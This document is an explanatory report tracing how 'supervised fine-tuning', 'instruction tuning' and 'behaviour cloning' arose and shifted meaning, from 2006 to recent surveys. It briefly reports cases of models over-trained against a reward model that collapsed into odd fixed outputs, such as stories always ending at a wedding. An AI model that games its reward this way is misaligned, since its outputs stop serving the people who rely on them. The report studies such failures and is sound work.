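# "Supervised fine-tuning" (SFT) and "instruction tuning": the history and meanings of the terms

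## Before 2021: where "supervised fine-tuning" and "behavior cloning" came from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), instruction tuning and behavior cloning are names for the training that first turns a text-predicting language model into one that answers requests. Researchers now often use them as synonyms, but the names come from different research traditions, and the same term has referred to quite different kinds of training. In a 2018 paper, "supervised fine-tuning" can mean training a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, while in a recent model description it may mean training on long solutions that another model generated. A reader therefore can't tell from the term alone what the training data looked like or who wrote it.

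### The training in outline

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper.

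Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on a much smaller, more specific dataset. Post-training is all the training a developer gives a model after pretraining. Besides SFT, it often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. SFT requires a person or program to supply the answers, while RLHF only requires people to recognise the better of two.

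An SFT example today consists of a prompt x and a target response with tokens y₁ to y_T. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), with the sum running over the response tokens, t = 1 to T.

For example, a target answer might have two tokens, "Yes" and a full stop. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 after the prompt, and the full stop a probability of 0.25 after the prompt and "Yes", the loss is about 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This equals −log 0.125, the negative log of the probability of the whole answer. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.21. The full stop's probability is always calculated after the target's first token, "Yes", even if the model would have generated a different token there.

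Apart from the missing prompt terms, this is the pretraining loss. The prompt is still part of the model's input and affects every probability in the sum, but developers usually leave its tokens out of the loss, which is called prompt masking. The user writes the prompt, so the model doesn't need to learn to produce it. Prompt tokens can also dominate the loss if they are included. If the prompt is a 2,000-token document and the answer is a 50-token summary, about 98% of the terms would reward predicting the document. Masking is only a convention, however, and the best-known early use of supervised fine-tuning on a language model did roughly the opposite.

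### Layer by layer, 2006 to 2010

The earliest use of "supervised fine-tuning" found for this report is in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010), which is more about image recognition than language. The paper describes a 2006 method that made it practical to train networks with many layers, which it summarises as "greedy layer-wise unsupervised pre-training" followed by supervised fine-tuning.

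The recipe first trains the layers one at a time, from the bottom up, without labels. The first layer learns to capture the main variations in the input, in one version by restoring an image from a copy with some pixels set to zero. The experimenter then freezes that layer, trains a second one on its output, and repeats the process for each further layer. In the last stage, supervised fine-tuning, the experimenter adds an output layer that gives a probability to each class (for images of handwritten digits, the ten digits) and trains the whole network on labelled examples, minimising the negative log-probability of the right class.

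"Supervised" specified that the final training used given outputs as targets, because fine-tuning at that time did not have to involve predicting a label. *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks* (2006) describes fine-tuning for networks that reconstruct their own input. In *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets*, Hinton et al. (2006) fine-tuned a network to model digit images and their labels jointly, so that it could generate both.

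Erhan and colleagues tested the effect of pre-training by training digit classifiers from as many as 400 random starting points. With pre-training, the test error fell steadily as they went from one hidden layer to four. Without it, the error rose beyond two layers, and they could not effectively train networks with five. They also found that the learned features looked much the same after 7.5 million supervised updates, with the lowest layer changing least. They argued that pre-training puts the parameters in a region that later training rarely leaves. Fine-tuning in these experiments was close to the literal sense of the term, a small adjustment, but the evidence comes from small image networks and doesn't show how far fine-tuning can change a language model.

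### GPT-1 and the film review

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues applied the two-stage scheme to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Their OpenAI model is now known as GPT-1. They cited the 2010 study as a forerunner, but trained the whole network at once rather than layer by layer, to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They wrote this objective as L1, the sum of the log-probabilities of each token given the tokens before it.

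Section 3.2 of the paper bears the title "Supervised fine-tuning". It starts from a labelled dataset C in which each example is a sequence of tokens x₁ to x_m with a label y. The network reads the sequence, and a newly added output layer turns the network's final internal state into a probability for each possible label. The objective is

L2(C) = Σ log P(y | x₁, …, x_m),

which training maximises (the same thing as minimising its negative). In most of the experiments the authors in fact maximised a combination,

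L3(C) = L2(C) + λ·L1(C), with λ = 0.5.

The extra term trained the network to keep predicting the tokens of the labelled texts while it learned to label them. Prompt masking removes this kind of term. Its benefit was doubtful even then, since the average score across the benchmark tasks was 74.7 with the term and 75.0 without it. Radford and colleagues interpreted the pattern as a gain on larger datasets and none on smaller ones. Without pretraining, the average fell to 59.9.

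Suppose the input is a one-line film review, "Slow to start, but the last half hour is wonderful", with the label "positive". In GPT-1's kind of fine-tuning, the new layer produces two numbers, say 0.8 for positive and 0.2 for negative, and the example contributes a label loss of −log 0.8, about 0.22. The layer can output only two numbers, so it can't give a reason or answer a different question about the film. Judging whether one sentence follows from another would require a new output layer and another round of fine-tuning from the pretrained model.

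In SFT today, the prompt might contain the review and the question "Did the reviewer like the film, and why?" The target would be a sentence such as "Yes, because the ending made up for the slow opening." The loss adds up a term for every token of that sentence, and at each step the model chooses from its entire vocabulary, which had around 40,000 entries in GPT-1. The model needs no new layer and can take a question about something else next. Both kinds of training raise the log-probability of a given target, so the formulas look alike, but the target in SFT is a piece of text rather than a class.

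"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training", the GPT-1 paper, came close to the textual version in a side experiment without fine-tuning. The experiment classified a review's sentiment by appending the word "very" and comparing the probabilities the pretrained model gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The more likely word was the prediction, so the label was a word the model might write. On this task and three others, such makeshift methods improved steadily during pretraining.

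### Cloning pilots and crane drivers

Behavioural cloning, in its original British spelling, came from a different problem, that of building an automatic controller for a crane or an aircraft when skilled operators cannot explain what they do. Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* describes an example in which eight students practised balancing a simulated pole on a moving cart, seeing only four unlabelled bars on a screen. Two who succeeded then tried to write their method as a program. After about a week they had many versions of about thirty lines each, none of which could complete the task. Later, one of the two gave a learning program about twenty seconds of recordings of his own control, which was by then more careful, and the program produced several controllers that worked.

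Bratko credits the phrase to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, and dates it to 1993. Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* (Slovenian for "behavioural cloning with machine learning methods"), also say that Michie proposed and named the method, but they cite both the 1993 work and a 1990 study of pole balancing by Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie. They give the standard formulation, in which a recording of the operator becomes a list of pairs (State, Action) and a learning program finds a function f such that Action = f(State). SFT on written answers fits this description if the state is the prompt and the response so far, and the action is the next token, so OpenAI could later apply both terms to language models.

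Behavior cloning was practiced before it had that name. Michie, in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, traces it to pole-balancing work that he and R. A. Chambers published in 1969. Their program, BOXES, divided the possible states of the pole and cart into compartments. It recorded whether a human pushed left or right in each compartment, and afterwards always made the push that the record favoured.

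The best-known early experiment used a flight simulator. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) logged what people did at the controls and used a program to turn the logs into an autopilot. Bain and Sammut (2001) describe the experiment in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times: take off, climb, level out, make two turns, line up with the runway, descend and land. Whenever a pilot changed a control setting, the simulator stored the new setting with the aircraft's speed, altitude, heading and so on from a moment earlier, to allow for human reaction time. This produced about 90,000 records.

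The researchers divided each flight into seven stages. For each stage, they used a standard learning program to build four decision trees, which are nested if-then tests, one each for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps. The rule in one pilot's take-off tree for the elevator was roughly to pull well back on the stick if the aircraft was moving and its nose was still low, and otherwise to hold the pitch level. They kept the three pilots' data separate because people fly the same plan in different ways. Michie reports that in four different tasks, too, the best clones came from one person's examples. The autopilot also relied on handwritten code to detect which stage the flight had reached and switch to the matching trees.

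The resulting autopilot flew very smoothly, and in one respect better than its teachers. Michie and his colleagues called this ability of a clone to surpass its original the clean-up effect. The explanation, which goes back to the 1969 work, is that people act inconsistently even in the same situation, and a program that follows the majority of their recorded actions averages out the lapses. If someone pushes the right way seven times in ten, the program pushes the right way every time. In the flight experiment, pruning the decision trees (cutting away branches that rested on few or inconsistent records) seems to have had the same effect.

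Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the person makes every time. The clean-up effect also depends on choosing the most common action. A model that has learned the 70:30 split exactly and then samples from it, as language models often do when they write, will repeat the person's lapses at the same rate. Bratko says that experimenters observed the effect in every domain they had tried, but only occasionally.

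But all these authors report that clones were brittle. Urbančič and Bratko found that a slightly different starting state could give a clone serious trouble in flying or crane driving, and Bain and Sammut write that a clone can fail entirely in a situation outside its training data. Part of the cause is that a competent pilot seldom gets into a bad position, so the logs contain few examples of recovering from one. Once a small error takes the clone somewhere the pilot never was, it has few examples to base its next action on, and errors can compound. SFT has the same problem in principle, because the model learns to predict each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens but in use has to continue from its own.

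Urbančič and Bratko thought a more important reason was that the clones only reacted, with no understanding of the operator's goals or of cause and effect. Michie describes a version of the pole-and-cart task in which the score depended mainly on how often the cart crossed the middle of the track. The human expert balanced the pole a little unevenly, and correcting the wobbles carried the cart back and forth across the line. Michie remarks that the clone had not been given any goal besides mimicry. It kept the pole steadier than the expert did, stayed near the middle without crossing it, and scored badly.

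## 2020 to 2022: two research lines give the words different meanings

GPT-1's supervised fine-tuning produced a separate model for each task. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers developed two ways to fine-tune one language model to carry out many kinds of requests. A group at Google rewrote existing research datasets as instructions and called training on them "instruction tuning". OpenAI paid people to write good answers, and its researchers called training on those answers "behavior cloning" in some papers and "supervised fine-tuning" in others. Both groups trained models to predict a target text token by token, so "instruction tuning" and "supervised fine-tuning" differed mainly in the data they implied.

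### FLAN and the multitask sense

GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI published in 2020, could do many tasks if the prompt included a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). It often did much worse with only a description of the task (zero-shot prompting). In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tried to close this gap with instruction tuning, which they defined as "finetuning language models on a collection of datasets described via instructions". Their 137-billion-parameter base model was poor at following instructions. When they asked it to translate "The dog runs." into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". They named the fine-tuned version FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net.

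To build the training data, Wei and colleagues collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by task type, such as translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another). For each dataset they wrote ten templates, short instructions with gaps for the contents of an example. For film reviews, the instruction might be to decide whether a review is positive or negative. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for instance with an instruction to write a review with a given sentiment.

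The researchers put each training example into a randomly chosen template. For classification tasks, the prompt also listed the permitted answers, since a model might otherwise spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes". They used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset so that large datasets would not dominate. Fine-tuning took less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining.

To test whether FLAN could do a type of task it had never trained on, Wei and colleagues held out whole clusters. Before testing natural language inference, they removed every inference dataset from the training data. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is a very similar task. Each held-out cluster required its own training run, so the published FLAN results come from several models.

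Zero-shot FLAN did better than zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These counts slightly overstate FLAN's performance, because they use the template that worked best on a small development set. FLAN gained little on tasks that already consisted of continuing a text. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, many of them phrased as unfinished sentences, it beat its base model on only three.

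To test whether the improvement came only from training on many tasks, Wei and colleagues trained versions without instructions. One was trained on only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation. Another had a tag naming the task and dataset before each input. Across four held-out clusters, FLAN averaged 55.2 and the version without tags averaged 37.3. The tagged version averaged 46.6 when the test prompts were instructions and 47.0 when they were tags.

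The version without tags was at a disadvantage because its training data neither identified the task nor included instructions, which appeared only in the test. The tagged version, tested with tags, is a fairer comparison, and it still scored about eight points below FLAN. Adding more datasets to each cluster also improved performance, by almost 10% on average. The number of templates per dataset made very little difference.

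Wei and colleagues also repeated the experiment at five model sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning clearly improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 billion parameters and above, but made it worse at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity.

### Natural Instructions and T0

Other groups were doing similar training under other names, and their results suggest that the harm to small models was not a general rule. In April 2021, five months before the FLAN paper, *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Natural Instructions dataset to test "cross-task generalization", the ability to do an unseen task from its instructions.

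Mishra and colleagues took the instructions that researchers had given to crowdworkers when creating nine earlier datasets and split them into 61 small tasks with 193,000 examples. The instructions could include a definition of the task, things to avoid, and good and bad examples with reasons, so they were much fuller than FLAN's, which were typically one sentence.

The model they fine-tuned, BART, had about 140 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of FLAN's size. On unseen tasks it did 19% better with the instructions than without them, and it kept improving as the number of training tasks grew. This comparison differs slightly from Wei and colleagues' because both versions of BART were fine-tuned and the instructions included worked examples. But if extra tasks merely used up a small model's capacity, BART should have got worse at unseen tasks as the researchers added more training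 tasks.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, October 2021) presented T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. T0 outperformed its untuned version on every held-out dataset, and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 despite being about 16 times smaller. It is only a little larger than the models that performed worse after instruction tuning in Google's experiment. But its network design and pretraining were different, so the result doesn't directly contradict FLAN's. The 8-billion threshold is best read as a finding about one family of models and one training mixture.

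The T0 paper and the FLAN paper are easy to confuse because both count 62 datasets and 12 tasks, but they select and group the datasets differently. T0's prompts came from an open call to researchers, 36 of whom contributed. Sanh and colleagues found that more prompts per dataset improved the typical score on held-out tasks and made the model less sensitive to wording, whereas extra templates had hardly mattered for FLAN.

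Sanh and colleagues were also more cautious than Wei and colleagues about what the model learned. Wei and colleagues expected that a model trained on enough tasks described by instructions would learn to follow instructions in general. Sanh and colleagues took no position on this, since other studies had questioned whether prompts worked because of their meaning. They claimed only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks at once and that such training carries over to new tasks. The term "instruction tuning" therefore suggests why the method works, while "multitask prompted training" only describes the procedure.

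### OpenAI's wording from paper to paper

OpenAI's researchers came to the subject from RLHF. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned pretrained models on posts paired with summaries the posters had written. The filtered set contained 123,169 posts, of which they held back about 5% for validation. They called the resulting models "supervised baselines" because they wanted to show that RLHF could do better. These models also produced the first summaries for people to compare, and were the starting point for both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

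The abbreviation SFT appears in their formula for the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log[π^RL(y|x) / π^SFT(y|x)]

Here x is a post, y is a summary and r is the reward model's score. The model in training gives the summary probability π^RL(y|x), and the original supervised model gives it probability π^SFT(y|x). If reinforcement learning has made a summary ten times as probable, the formula subtracts β·log 10, or about 2.3β, from the score. This penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. "SFT" marks the model that reinforcement learning starts from.

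A year later, many of the same people used the older term, "behavioral cloning" or "behavior cloning (BC)", in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). They had contractors summarise passages of novels, and then summarise the summaries. They explained behavioral cloning on this material as supervised fine-tuning with the standard cross-entropy loss, the token-by-token loss described earlier. They cited Bain and Sammut, who had written about cloning pilots, for the idea of learning from demonstrations. They also met a version of the pilots' problem, because when the model summarised its own summaries, its input differed from its training data.

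*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) equates two terms in the phrase "behavior cloning (i.e., supervised fine-tuning)". Its model answered questions by using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary that included the question and the visible part of the page, and issued a command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The researchers recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions in this way, and trained the model to predict the people's commands. This is very close to the original meaning of behavioural cloning, where the input was an aircraft's state and the output was a movement of the stick.

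The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called rejection sampling. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues concluded that human feedback was essential, because they would not expect imitation alone to pass 50%. They added that an imitating model might still pass 50% by being less noisy than the people it copied, the clean-up effect Michie had described.

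### InstructGPT's first step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made "supervised fine-tuning (SFT)" the name of one step in the three-step training of InstructGPT. In that paper, "InstructGPT" normally means the model after all three steps, though OpenAI also used the name for deployed models that were trained differently.

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
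2. Reward modelling: contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the reward model on the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning against the reward model, with about 31,000 prompts and a penalty like the one in the Reddit work.

The SFT training set had 12,725 prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of them, and the other 1,430 came from OpenAI customers trying out earlier models on a web page called the Playground. There were fewer distinct tasks than prompts, because contractors often wrote one instruction with several example questions and answers, and the researchers then built several training prompts from it by sampling different sets of examples. Most demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

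Ouyang and colleagues trained the model for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. It began to overfit after the first, with its loss getting worse on demonstrations outside the training set. But further passes still raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so the model's answers improved even as it got worse at predicting what a contractor would write.

Even within this project, "the SFT model" can refer to two different models. One was trained for 16 epochs and served as a baseline. Reinforcement learning started from the other, which was trained on the demonstrations for two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

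"Demonstration fine-tuning" seems to have been a description rather than a fixed term. OpenAI's papers call the data "demonstrations" and the training "supervised learning", "behavior cloning" or "supervised fine-tuning". The company's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), likewise uses "human-written demonstrations" for the data and "supervised learning baselines" for the models.

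### An example of each

The table compares an example from FLAN's data with an InstructGPT-style prompt, which OpenAI's researchers wrote to resemble real users' prompts. The answer to the InstructGPT-style prompt is invented for illustration.

| | FLAN | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "I packed up my belongings. What is the cause?" Two options follow: hunting for a new apartment, or moving out of the old one. | "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" |
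| Target | The option about moving out | "1. Ask to join a project outside your usual team. 2. Have lunch with someone whose job interests you…", and so on to five |
| Source of the prompt | A dataset item in a researcher's template | A customer or a contractor |
| Source of the target | The existing dataset | A contractor, who wrote it for this prompt |
| Acceptable answers | One | Very many |

The loss treats both targets the same way, as strings of tokens to make more probable. The FLAN example mostly teaches the model to recognise what a question asks for and give the answer in the expected form. The InstructGPT example also reflects many choices that the prompt leaves open, such as how long and how practical each idea should be, and what tone to use.

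### OpenAI's comparison of the two kinds of data

Ouyang and colleagues compared the two kinds of data. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data, and separately on a million examples from the largest version of T0's data. For each model, they kept the checkpoint (a saved state of the model) that scored best on their reward model. Contractors then compared the outputs with those of the SFT baseline, a GPT-3 of the same size fine-tuned on demonstrations. The prompts came from customers whose data was not in the training set.

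The model trained on FLAN's data won 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT baseline, and the one trained on T0's data won 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues called the two models "slightly worse" than the baseline, which seems too mild because each lost roughly seven in ten comparisons. In separate ratings on a seven-point scale, both did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt.

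The amount of training doesn't explain the gap. The chosen checkpoints were each trained on 896,000 examples, while the SFT baseline was trained on 12,725 examples 16 times, or about 204,000 in total. In the FLAN run, the reward model's score had levelled off after about 400,000 examples.

The same paper reports wider margins for InstructGPT, which people preferred to the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time and to the T0-trained model 79% of the time. But InstructGPT had also been trained with RLHF, so these figures combine the effect of RLHF with the effect of the data. Only the figures for the SFT baseline compare one kind of supervised training with another.

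Ouyang and colleagues offered two explanations. Research datasets favour tasks that a program can score automatically, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also argued that research datasets can hardly match the variety of what real users type.

Both explanations are about the prompts. The experiment changed the prompts and the answers together, so it can't show how much the contractors' answers contributed. A model trained on customers' prompts with answers from another source might have done just as well.

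The test also favoured OpenAI's data. The prompts came from OpenAI's own users, who were trying early InstructGPT models in the Playground, and the judges came from the same group of contractors who had written the demonstrations. The reward model used to pick the checkpoints was also trained on that group's preferences. The result is good evidence of what OpenAI's customers wanted from a GPT-3 model in 2021 and early 2022, but weaker evidence about instruction following in general. A test on unseen research tasks might have produced the opposite result.

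Researchers could use both kinds of data together. InstructGPT's reward model started from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public research datasets, a choice Ouyang and colleagues attributed mostly to "historical reasons". They also expected that a model able to follow the widest range of instructions would be trained on both.

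## 2022 to 2024: the terms merge and model names mislead

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, a widely used model, with supervised fine-tuning alone, but for most of 2022 many researchers believed it had used RLHF. OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for models trained either way. In 2023, as more groups built their own assistants, "instruction tuning" and "SFT" increasingly came to mean the same stage of training. Some authors still distinguished the two terms but disagreed about the difference.

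### Three kinds of InstructGPT

In their abstract, Ouyang and colleagues use the name InstructGPT for the models trained with RLHF. A footnote uses it more loosely, for "earlier versions of the InstructGPT models", which OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations. OpenAI released that earlier version in January 2021, according to its announcement of 27 January 2022. It was probably the model customers knew as davinci-instruct-beta.

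The announcement also used the name for a third group, the models now available to customers through OpenAI's API. According to the main text, "these InstructGPT models" had become the default, and RLHF was the core technique for training InstructGPT. But a footnote described the deployed models as updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data by a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI promised to describe the method in a later publication.

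The deployed models included text-davinci-001 and, later, text-davinci-002. OpenAI eventually listed their training method as "FeedME" in an online index of its models for researchers. FeedME was SFT on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that contractors had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI used the ratings only to select training text, and the new model learned to predict the selected outputs token by token, just as it did the human demonstrations. RLHF instead trains a model on scores for its own answers.

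The index listed text-davinci-003 as trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* made the same distinction, calling text-davinci-003 a "true" RLHF model and describing its predecessor's training as supervised fine-tuning. Scale AI had supplied some of OpenAI's contractors, so it was well placed to know the difference.

### A post about the number 97

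The best-known mistake caused by this confusion is in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. Its author, who writes as janus, was working at the AI safety company Conjecture when the post appeared on 8 November 2022. The title originally ended with the words "due to RLHF".

The term "mode collapse", as janus used it, meant a drastic bias towards particular outputs. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always answered that there was no one answer to the question, often giving individual tokens probabilities above 99%. Its answers barely varied even at a temperature of 1, which samples from the model's probabilities without sharpening them. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002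 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the prompt changed text-davinci-002's top choice, but that choice often still had a probability between 10% and 70%.

Some readers suggested that this was only a lower effective temperature, which raising the temperature setting could undo. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reports that at 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. Editing an answer halfway through often didn't help either. In one case, janus inserted a sentence about people who naively mistake shadows for substance, and the model still ended with exactly the same sentence as before.

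RLHF seemed a natural explanation, because pretraining rewards a model for spreading its probability over all plausible continuations, whereas reinforcement learning can reward it for putting nearly all its probability on whatever scores best. But on 19 November janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which reported, citing "multiple credible sources", that OpenAI had not used reinforcement learning on this model. janus wrote that the observations still stood and that readers should mentally replace "RLHF" with "mystery method". janus could not remember how the assumption that the model was trained with RLHF had become an accepted fact, and had discussed its odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting.

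### Why the correction did not clear RLHF

The correction showed that a model could behave in this way without any reinforcement learning of its own, but not that RLHF was harmless, or even that it had played no part in this case. When a reader asked which models had generated the highly rated outputs, Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If RLHF had given some of them this behavior, SFT on their outputs could have passed it on.

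Selection can also narrow a model's answers. Suppose an earlier model gives a hedged answer 40% of the time and each of two definite answers 30% of the time. If contractors give top marks to 60% of the hedged answers but only 10% of the definite ones, and only top-rated answers are kept, then 80% of the remaining examples are hedged (0.24 out of 0.30). A model trained on them will hedge about twice as often as the earlier model. In this way, people's preferences can shape a model through supervised training alone.

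There was separate evidence against RLHF. janus had described a model at OpenAI that researchers accidentally trained too hard against a reward for positive sentiment, after which its stories always ended up at a wedding party. The account came second-hand from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. The summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues included a similar case, where too much training against the reward model produced summaries that all followed one odd template, with spelling mistakes. Both cases were extreme, so they don't show that ordinary RLHF has the same effect.

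In March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared the supervised model with text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF. Text-davinci-003 did not show the preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the other two models. The post suggested that RLHF might even protect against collapse, because it penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point and ordinary SFT does not.

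That argument is weaker than it looks, because InstructGPT's training penalized drifting from the supervised model. If SFT had already narrowed the answers, the penalty would have helped to keep them narrow. Commenters also objected to the measurement. One had found text-davinci-003 much worse than its predecessor at writing varied poetry, and pointed out that a model can have many likely next words at every step and still end every story at a wedding. Measuring the spread of probabilities for the next token would miss this. Four prompts about random numbers can't settle the question, and OpenAI had not published enough about either model's training for outsiders to isolate the effect of RLHF.

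### Did OpenAI mislead its readers?

A later LessWrong post accused OpenAI of lying about its research. In the argument that followed, the accuser said OpenAI had lied, or at the very least been extremely misleading, for ten months, from the January announcement until the model index, which the accuser dated to October 2022. The gap may have been slightly longer, because a reader who replied to janus's correction of 19 November called the index "just released". The accuser also challenged others to name one person who had read the January announcement correctly at the time.

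A defender of OpenAI replied that the company had never explicitly stated that text-davinci-002 was the RLHF model in the paper. A very careful reader could have noticed the footnote about a different method, and individual OpenAI researchers did correct the mistake. But the defender conceded that the mistake was easy to make and that OpenAI as an organisation had done little to clear it up.

The charge of misleading readers is well supported. The main text of the announcement called the deployed models InstructGPT and named RLHF as InstructGPT's core technique, so readers concluded that the deployed models were trained with RLHF. "Slightly different" was also a poor description of a method that left out reinforcement learning, unless training on highly rated outputs counts as a kind of reinforcement learning, as some researchers think it does. Lying is harder to establish, because the footnote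 disclosed a difference and nothing published shows an intent to deceive.

The index did not end the confusion. *Interactive Natural Language Processing*, a survey from May 2023, correctly separates text-davinci-002 from the later RLHF models. But the survey also lists code-davinci-002 as a model with supervised training on instructions, although the March comparison treated that model as the base from which OpenAI built text-davinci-002. The survey also uses a hybrid term, "supervised instruction tuning", where OpenAI's index had "supervised fine-tuning".

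### Alpaca and Llama 2

Stanford researchers made Alpaca (2023) by using one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to generate instructions and responses from a set of initial examples, then fine-tuning another model on the results. The training examples had the same form as InstructGPT's, an instruction followed by a response, but a model had written most of the text. This method fitted neither FLAN's sense of "instruction tuning" nor OpenAI's sense of "SFT".

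Other researchers classed Alpaca as instruction tuning almost immediately. *Chinese Fine-Grained Financial Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2023) treats it as a notable example and, in the same paragraph, cites the InstructGPT paper for the aim of instruction tuning. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* likewise discusses existing datasets, human-annotated data and model-written data under one heading. By mid-2023, then, a dataset could count as instruction-tuning data because of its format alone, whether people or a model had written it.

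Cost was one reason to let models write the answers. Chip Huyen reports figures from Llama 2 author Thomas Scialom in *Post-Training*, part of the textbook *AI Engineering* (O'Reilly). A human-written answer cost Meta about $25, while a comparison between two answers cost $3.50. At $25 each, InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations would have cost about $318,000.

Meta used both terms to describe the training of Llama 2 (2023). It called the first stage of post-training "SFT" and used "instruction tuning" to describe the publicly available data it started that stage with. Meta then moved on to answers written for the project.

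Outside Meta, "instruction tuning" could also name the SFT stage. A table of models in *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) has only two columns for training after pretraining, one for instruction tuning and one for RLHF. Llama 2 has a tick in both, so Meta's SFT stage has to count as instruction tuning. The survey still defines the term much as the FLAN paper did, but it cites InstructGPT alongside FLAN and T0, which stretches the definition to cover a different kind of data.

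### Synonyms, subset or opposites

That survey describes instruction tuning as "highly related to" supervised fine-tuning but doesn't equate the two. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of his online book about RLHF, Nathan Lambert presents "instruction fine-tuning (IFT)" and "supervised fine-tuning (SFT)" as two common names for training on large collections of instructions, and "instruction tuning" as the colloquial form. His example code also uses both terms. The script is in a folder named for instruction tuning, and the name of the settings file in that folder begins with "sft".

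Lambert attributes the merger to two converging trends. Researchers had begun to put every task into a common text format, as in FLAN and T0, and had found that prompting could get one large model to do many tasks, though less reliably than explicit training on instructions. This explains why the method spread, but it leaves out the separate history of the terms at OpenAI, where SFT was the step before RLHF.

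Other authors treat instruction tuning as one kind of SFT. *Understanding LLMs* (2024) defines SFT as training on a labelled dataset for a target task, and instruction tuning as "a specific form of SFT" that uses pairs of instructions and outputs. The Chinese finance paper also makes it a subset, but divides SFT into instruction tuning, typically with single questions and answers, and conversation tuning, with longer exchanges. By this division, Alpaca is instruction-tuned, while Vicuna, which was trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, is conversation-tuned. Under Lambert's usage, both would be instruction-tuned.

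A third group uses the two terms for different things. *Salute the Classic* (2024), a paper about machine translation, reserves SFT for adapting a model to a specific task or domain, such as text classification, and cites Alpaca for instruction tuning. This is close to what SFT meant in the GPT-1 paper. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) similarly says that SFT produces a model for one task, while instruction tuning teaches a model to generalise to unseen ones. But it names InstructGPT as a success of instruction tuning, and OpenAI called that model's supervised step SFT. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) still describes SFT as distinct from instruction tuning, which it places under "adaptive fine-tuning".

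The same two training examples therefore get different names:

| Usage | A film review with only the label "positive" | A request with a written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, as in *Instruction Fine-Tuning* | Older, task-specific fine-tuning | SFT or instruction tuning |
| Subset, as in *Understanding LLMs* | SFT only | SFT, and more specifically instruction tuning |
| Separate, as in *Salute the Classic* | SFT | Instruction tuning |

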